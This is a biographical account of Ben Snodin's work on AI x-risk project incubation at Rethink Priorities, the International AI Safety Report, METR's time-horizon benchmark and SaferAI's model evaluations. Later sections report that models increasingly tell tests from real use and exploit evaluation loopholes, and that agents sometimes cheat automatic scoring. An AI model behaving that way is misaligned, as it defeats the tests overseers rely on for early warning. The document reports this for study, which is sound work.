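Snodin's team had the same difficulty judging its own work, and it chose launches and documents as its targets. Rethink Priorities (2023) published the team's strategy on 8 May. Snodin was its main author, but the members had decided on it together, so it is better evidence of team policy than of Snodin's own opinions. The team planned to spend 65% of its time on "longtermist entrepreneurship", 25% on broad questions such as how the effective altruism movement should grow, and 10% on whatever came up.

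After three months of looking at alternatives, every member's first choice was to help launch projects. They thought this could have a large effect and that the movement had neglected it. Rethink Priorities also had a strong operations team to support new organisations. Many of the ideas they had considered as megaprojects looked worthwhile at a small scale, so the loss of FTX money did not rule them out.

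The team would research ideas and turn the best into detailed plans, find founders, and then support them with things such as fundraising, advice and operations. To choose between ideas, it used a weighted factor model, which combines an idea's scores on several criteria, giving some more weight than others. In 2022 the criteria were the reduction in existential risk, cost, tractability (how feasible progress is), the risk of doing harm, and how well the project suited Rethink Priorities. The team also looked at how much its scorers disagreed. A later list on Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* page keeps impact, cost and the risk of harm, but replaces tractability and fit with neglectedness and how easily a founder could run a pilot.

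The team planned to try three ways of finding founders. It would take finished plans to a group of entrepreneurs that Mike McCormick was bringing together, look for exceptional people and then find projects to suit them, and hire one or two "founders in residence" for 3 to 12 months to develop their own ideas. The team worried that a residence might attract good researchers who were weak at running things. They also wrote that they lacked experience launching projects and would depend heavily on outside advice. They did not know whether they could raise the money to hire more people.

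The plan changed within five weeks. On 12 June Snodin announced that the four people working on it (Snodin, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jam Kraprayoon and Renan Araujo) would drop everything except the incubator, which would help launch only AI-related projects for the rest of 2023. Most of their best ideas already concerned AI, and growing public attention seemed to have made some of those ideas easier to carry out.

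### From a list of ideas to two founders

The team found outside founders for only one project in 2023, a programme to steer students towards careers in US AI policy. Buhl and Kraprayoon (2023) included the idea in *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, a list of twenty project ideas published on 21 June. They named "field building for AI policy" as one of the five most promising, alongside better information security at AI companies and coordination between them.

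Rethink Priorities argued in its founder advertisement that people who wanted to research AI safety or governance already had a fairly clear career path, but those who wanted to work in Congress or a federal agency did not, so policymakers often lacked the expertise they needed. A founder would start with a cheap pilot, perhaps a policy competition on a campus, and had to be motivated to reduce extreme risks from AI. Experience of US policy was desirable but not essential. Full-time pay was $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax. Applications closed on 25 September.

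Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena. Joseph had founded a university-based charity that raised $300,000 in three years, and Saxena was a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law and at a legal software start-up. In *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, a grant application on the website Manifund, Araujo wrote that the two would spend four to six months from January 2024 designing and running the pilot. Araujo also listed the ways it could fail: the money might run out, the pilot might achieve nothing or do harm, and the founders, who had never worked together, might not get on.

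Araujo also made the $25,000 grant and disclosed the conflicts of interest: the idea came from Araujo's former team, Araujo would help oversee the project, and Rethink Priorities sponsored Araujo's new employer. Araujo saw these ties partly as an advantage, because they would allow more supervision than most grants get. But because of them, the grant is weak evidence of what an independent funder would have thought.

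The pilot's results are harder to trace. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* includes a Vista Institute for AI Policy in a partial list of projects the organization supported in 2024. The list does not name the institute's founders, so it is unclear from the list whether the institute was the same project under a new name.

### What Snodin concluded in December

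On 19 December 2023, shortly before the founders were due to start, Snodin published *Incubating AI x-risk projects: some personal reflections* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Snodin stressed that the reflections were quick, low-confidence opinions that colleagues might not share.

The team began with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and found a founding team for one. It also ran an AI advocacy project itself from June.

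| Plan in May 2023 | Position in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Launch one promising project by the end of October | Founders due to start in early January |
| Write five detailed project plans by the end of June | Late or no longer a priority |
| Publish 11 pieces of research or project ideas by the end of the year | Late or no longer a priority |
| Finish one piece of research on movement strategy by the end of October | Dropped in June |
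| Look for exceptional founders, then find projects for them | No concerted attempt |
| Hire one or two founders in residence | Not tried; funding looked very hard to get |

The launch date had already slipped once. A funding appeal to hire a research fellow gives the end of November as the target (Manifund, 2023). Snodin thought the original goals had been ambitious and counted the delay as only a small to moderate mark against the team.

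Incubation had taken about 2.5 years of full-time work, not counting the advocacy project. From this, Snodin estimated very roughly that five similar people could launch two projects a year. The estimate extrapolates from a single launch and doesn't account for whether the projects do any good.

Even so, the team was giving up incubation as its default approach. It would look at other ways to support important projects, such as running them itself, while it decided what to do next. Snodin was also stepping back, but wrote that this was not the reason for the change.

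Funding was the biggest problem. After FTX collapsed, money was even harder to raise than the team had expected. Funders weren't sure the field needed more projects rather than better ones, and some doubted that giving founders an idea works as well as letting them find their own. Funders also didn't find the team's experience especially convincing. Because new projects compete with existing ones when money is short, Snodin thought each launch was worth less than the team had assumed.

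Focusing on AI also made the work harder, though Snodin still thought it was the right decision. AI projects needed founders who knew the field, had contacts in it and cared about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do harm. This ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism. The team itself knew less about AI than about some other risks. Some of the best ideas, such as a new research agenda, needed an existing organisation rather than a new one.

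Snodin's third reason was that the available founders seemed weaker than expected. He acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin, because the team had run only one full search and could not offer much financial security. The advertised pay came to between $54,000 and $78,000 a year, with no guarantee beyond the pilot, which would put off many people with the experience the team wanted.

The year also changed some of Snodin's views. In a 2022 career post, Snodin had written that ideas were plentiful and that most important areas had surprisingly few people working on them. By the end of 2023, Snodin had found that most ideas needed far more work than expected before anyone could recommend them, and that at least one apparent gap was already crowded.

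### Advice and replies

Snodin mainly advised anyone planning an incubator to found something else first, because a track record makes it easier to advise founders, attract good ones and raise money. Waiting also had an advantage because Snodin expected funding for AI projects to improve within one to two years. Several approaches still seemed worth testing, including training a group of potential founders together, as the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship does, and putting much more effort into recruiting particular people.

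Snodin had also lost faith in the weighted factor model. When a reader asked why, Snodin replied that its results had not differed much from the team's first guesses, and that the scorers had known too little about each project for their scores to mean much. Snodin thought it would have been better to learn what people at the centre of AI safety thought, accepting that this risked bias and groupthink but believing their knowledge more than made up for it. Asking them may be a good way to judge which projects are practical, but it is a less convincing way to find neglected ones, since they have already chosen what to work on.

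Other commenters questioned how many new organisations the field needed. One thought that larger existing think tanks could start projects more effectively because they already had staff, money and a reputation, which fitted Snodin's experience. Another had previously argued against pursuing as many separate technical approaches to AI safety as possible, and so against founding organisations to pursue them. A third thought an AI policy organisation was an obvious one to found but wondered how many other ideas were nearly as good. Snodin's impression was that there were lots, if each had a well-suited founding team, which "might be quite a high bar".

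### Where the people and projects went

Araujo and Kraprayoon moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Rethink Priorities had launched to work on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. IAPS remains under Rethink Priorities' fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity handles a project's money and legal duties. Rethink Priorities later stopped listing an Existential Security team.

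The incubation page had claimed a record of "launching and/or supporting" four other projects. Boine and Snodin founded one of them, which became Successif. Another, Condor Camp, introduces Brazilian students to work on existential risk. It began as a research project of Araujo's and held its first retreat in 2022 with 13 students. Carmen Medina later took over as director. The Special Projects team, not Snodin's, gave operational help to the other two, the Existential Risk Alliance and Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Rethink Priorities was still supporting Epoch in 2024.

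Rethink Priorities continued to support new projects, sponsoring or incubating seven in 2024 with a forecast total budget of $6.45 million. It later commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected opportunities across 34 areas of AI safety. By then Snodin had left for the UK AI Security Institute.

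## The International AI Safety Report and model evaluation, 2024 to 2026

After Rethink Priorities, Snodin joined the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. While there, Snodin served on the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can do a wide variety of tasks.

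### Who does what on the report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, to chair what was first called the "State of the Science" report. *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a UK government press release of February 2024, announced a new name, a 32-member advisory panel and rules for producing the report. The rules drew on practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the United Nations.

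The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Bengio had the final say on the report's scope and wording. He appointed the writers and a group of senior advisers to help them. Governments nominated almost all of the panel's members, who commented on drafts and had to meet at least twice for each version. Bengio and the secretariat were to look for agreement within the panel. If they couldn't find it, Bengio decided, and members who still disagreed could add their views in a footnote or an appendix.

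The secretariat handled the administration of recruiting writers and advised Bengio on whom to choose. It worked with governments to set up the panel, called its meetings, collected its comments and coordinated the edits that followed. It met Bengio regularly and advised on making the report suitable for policymakers. It was also responsible for delivering the report on time and to a high standard. The rules scheduled the final version for the last quarter of 2024, but it came out on 29 January 2025.

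The secretariat also organised the outside review, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The acknowledgements list 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies as reviewers. These included SaferAI, where Snodin now works, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. SaferAI later tested Zhipu's model.

The government stated that neither governments nor industry had influenced the content. Bengio (2025) likewise wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that the independent experts had "full discretion" over it. The secretariat could still affect the report by advising on appointments and coordinating edits, but it had no authority to decide its content. Britain agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the countries involved settle on a permanent international home, and in February 2026 Britain was still sharing the work with Mila, an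 AI institute in Quebec.

### Snodin's place on the secretariat

The January 2025 edition lists Ben Snodin as one of eight secretariat members from the UK institute. Two more came from Mila, where Bengio was scientific director. The interim version from May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists a "UK Government Secretariat" without naming any of its British staff, so it is unclear whether Snodin worked on that version or joined later.

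Bruckamp gives the job title as project manager but does not mention the report. Others on the secretariat had the same title. Ben Clifford was project manager for the version presented at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the staff profile *Ben Clifford* from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Jonathan Barry of Mila was also a project manager for the report, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The official documents list the secretariat's tasks but not who did each one, so they don't show which ones Bruckamp handled.

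Snodin is not on any of the three later lists. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists nine people from the UK institute in October 2025. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists eight in November, and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine in February. Absence from one list doesn't prove that someone had left. Lambrini Das, for instance, is on the October and February lists but not the November one. Absence from all three is better evidence, and Snodin had probably left by autumn 2025.

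### The January 2025 edition and what overtook it

Bengio and 95 other experts organised the January 2025 edition around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. They grouped the risks by cause. Some come from misuse, such as using AI to commit fraud, manipulate public opinion, break into computers or make biological weapons. Others come from malfunctions, including false answers, bias and a possible future loss of human control. The rest are effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs, dependence on a few companies, pollution, and violations of privacy and copyright. The experts made no policy recommendations.

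Experts disagreed about several of these risks. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but some thought it implausible that AI would be able to in the next several years, while others thought it likely. They also disagreed about the pace of progress. If recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would be training some models with about 100 times the computing power used to train the largest model of 2023, but experts were divided on whether that would fix weaknesses such as unreliability on long computer tasks.

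This uncertainty leads to what Bengio and the other writers call the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, so policymakers often have to decide whether to act before there is much evidence about a risk. If they act early, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm. The writers describe two kinds of policy that might make the choice easier. One sets out in advance which protective measures will follow if new evidence of a danger appears. The other requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Both depend on tests that can find dangerous abilities, and Snodin took up this kind of work next.

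The writers finished the edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. The model had done much better than any before it on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He saw this as a sign that progress might stay fast or speed up, partly because developers had found that models do better when they use more computing power on each problem. But there was no public information yet on how o3 performed in the real world. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the writers assessed the risks.

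In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI could perform cyber tasks of low and medium complexity. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that during 2025, models began to complete cyber tasks that typically need a human with more than ten years' experience. In 2023, they had been at the level of someone with less than a year's experience.

The account of biological weapons became outdated in a similar way. In the first edition, the main sign of growing concern was that one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make such weapons.

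They also reported that testing had become less reliable. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This worsens the evidence dilemma, because those tests were supposed to provide early warning.

### Measuring AI by the length of the task

After the institute, Snodin did contract work for METR, which measures how well AI systems complete tasks on their own. According to the profile, the work focused on evaluating models for METR's time-horizon benchmark.

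A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI takes. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as the ability to run code, that let it work through a task in many steps. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results.

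METR first works out how long each task takes people. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them as quickly as possible. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

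Agents then attempt the same tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, it has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the fraction is one half.

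Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through both points has $h=2$ hours and $k=1$. It gives $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ for the half-hour tasks and $1/(1+4)=0.2$ for the eight-hour tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% time horizon is half an hour. A real fit uses far more data, and the curve will not pass through every point.

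The gap between those two horizons helps to explain a difference between editions of the safety report. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later, the second edition said that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter success rate rather than a decline in ability.

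METR gives a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that it added to its results in August 2025. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% is not its chance of success on every task of about that length.

By spring 2026 the best models were near the limits of what the benchmark could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is about seven times GPT-5's time horizon. METR had no figures at that point for some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

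Producing one of these figures takes at least a week or two. The evaluators connect the model to software that gives it tools, and adjust that software on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by finding a way to satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected its measurements. Work on evaluations for this benchmark would normally involve some of these steps. METR's page does not list who ran each evaluation, so it doesn't show which models Snodin worked on.

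The main objection to the measure is that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Real work often depends on knowing a project's history or dealing with other people, and there may be no automatic way to check its quality.

METR largely accepts this. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project, and says that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, which supports the trend more than any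 particular number. The time horizon is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but a 16-hour figure does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for two days.

A 50% success rate is also too unreliable for many uses. METR publishes 80% time horizons as well, and these have grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons. It does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

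### Model evaluations at SaferAI

Snodin now leads model evaluations at SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit. SaferAI reviewed both full editions of the International AI Safety Report and employs Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter of the second.

In 2026 SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run or modify it on their own computers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The models differed more in their refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark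 on it.

Because of those refusals, SaferAI had no complete set of cyber results for Opus 4.7, which makes the comparison of hacking ability less certain. But tests by the UK's AISI support the general finding. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. AISI measured only ability, so its results are not evidence for or against SaferAI's finding about refusals.

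Refusals also offer less protection in an open-weight model. Z.ai can put safeguards on the version it hosts, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can remove them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to the benefits for defenders. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and he said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thought this overstated the benefit because many targets, such as hospitals, can't adapt as fast as a ransomware group that changes its methods in a week.

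The Next Web quotes Papadatos but does not mention Snodin under either name. The evaluation falls within the area Snodin leads, but the profile does not give the job's start date or list the evaluations it has included, so Snodin's part in this one is undocumented. The posts on the profile, the newest from December 2023, predate both evaluation jobs and do not give Snodin's views on how to test AI.
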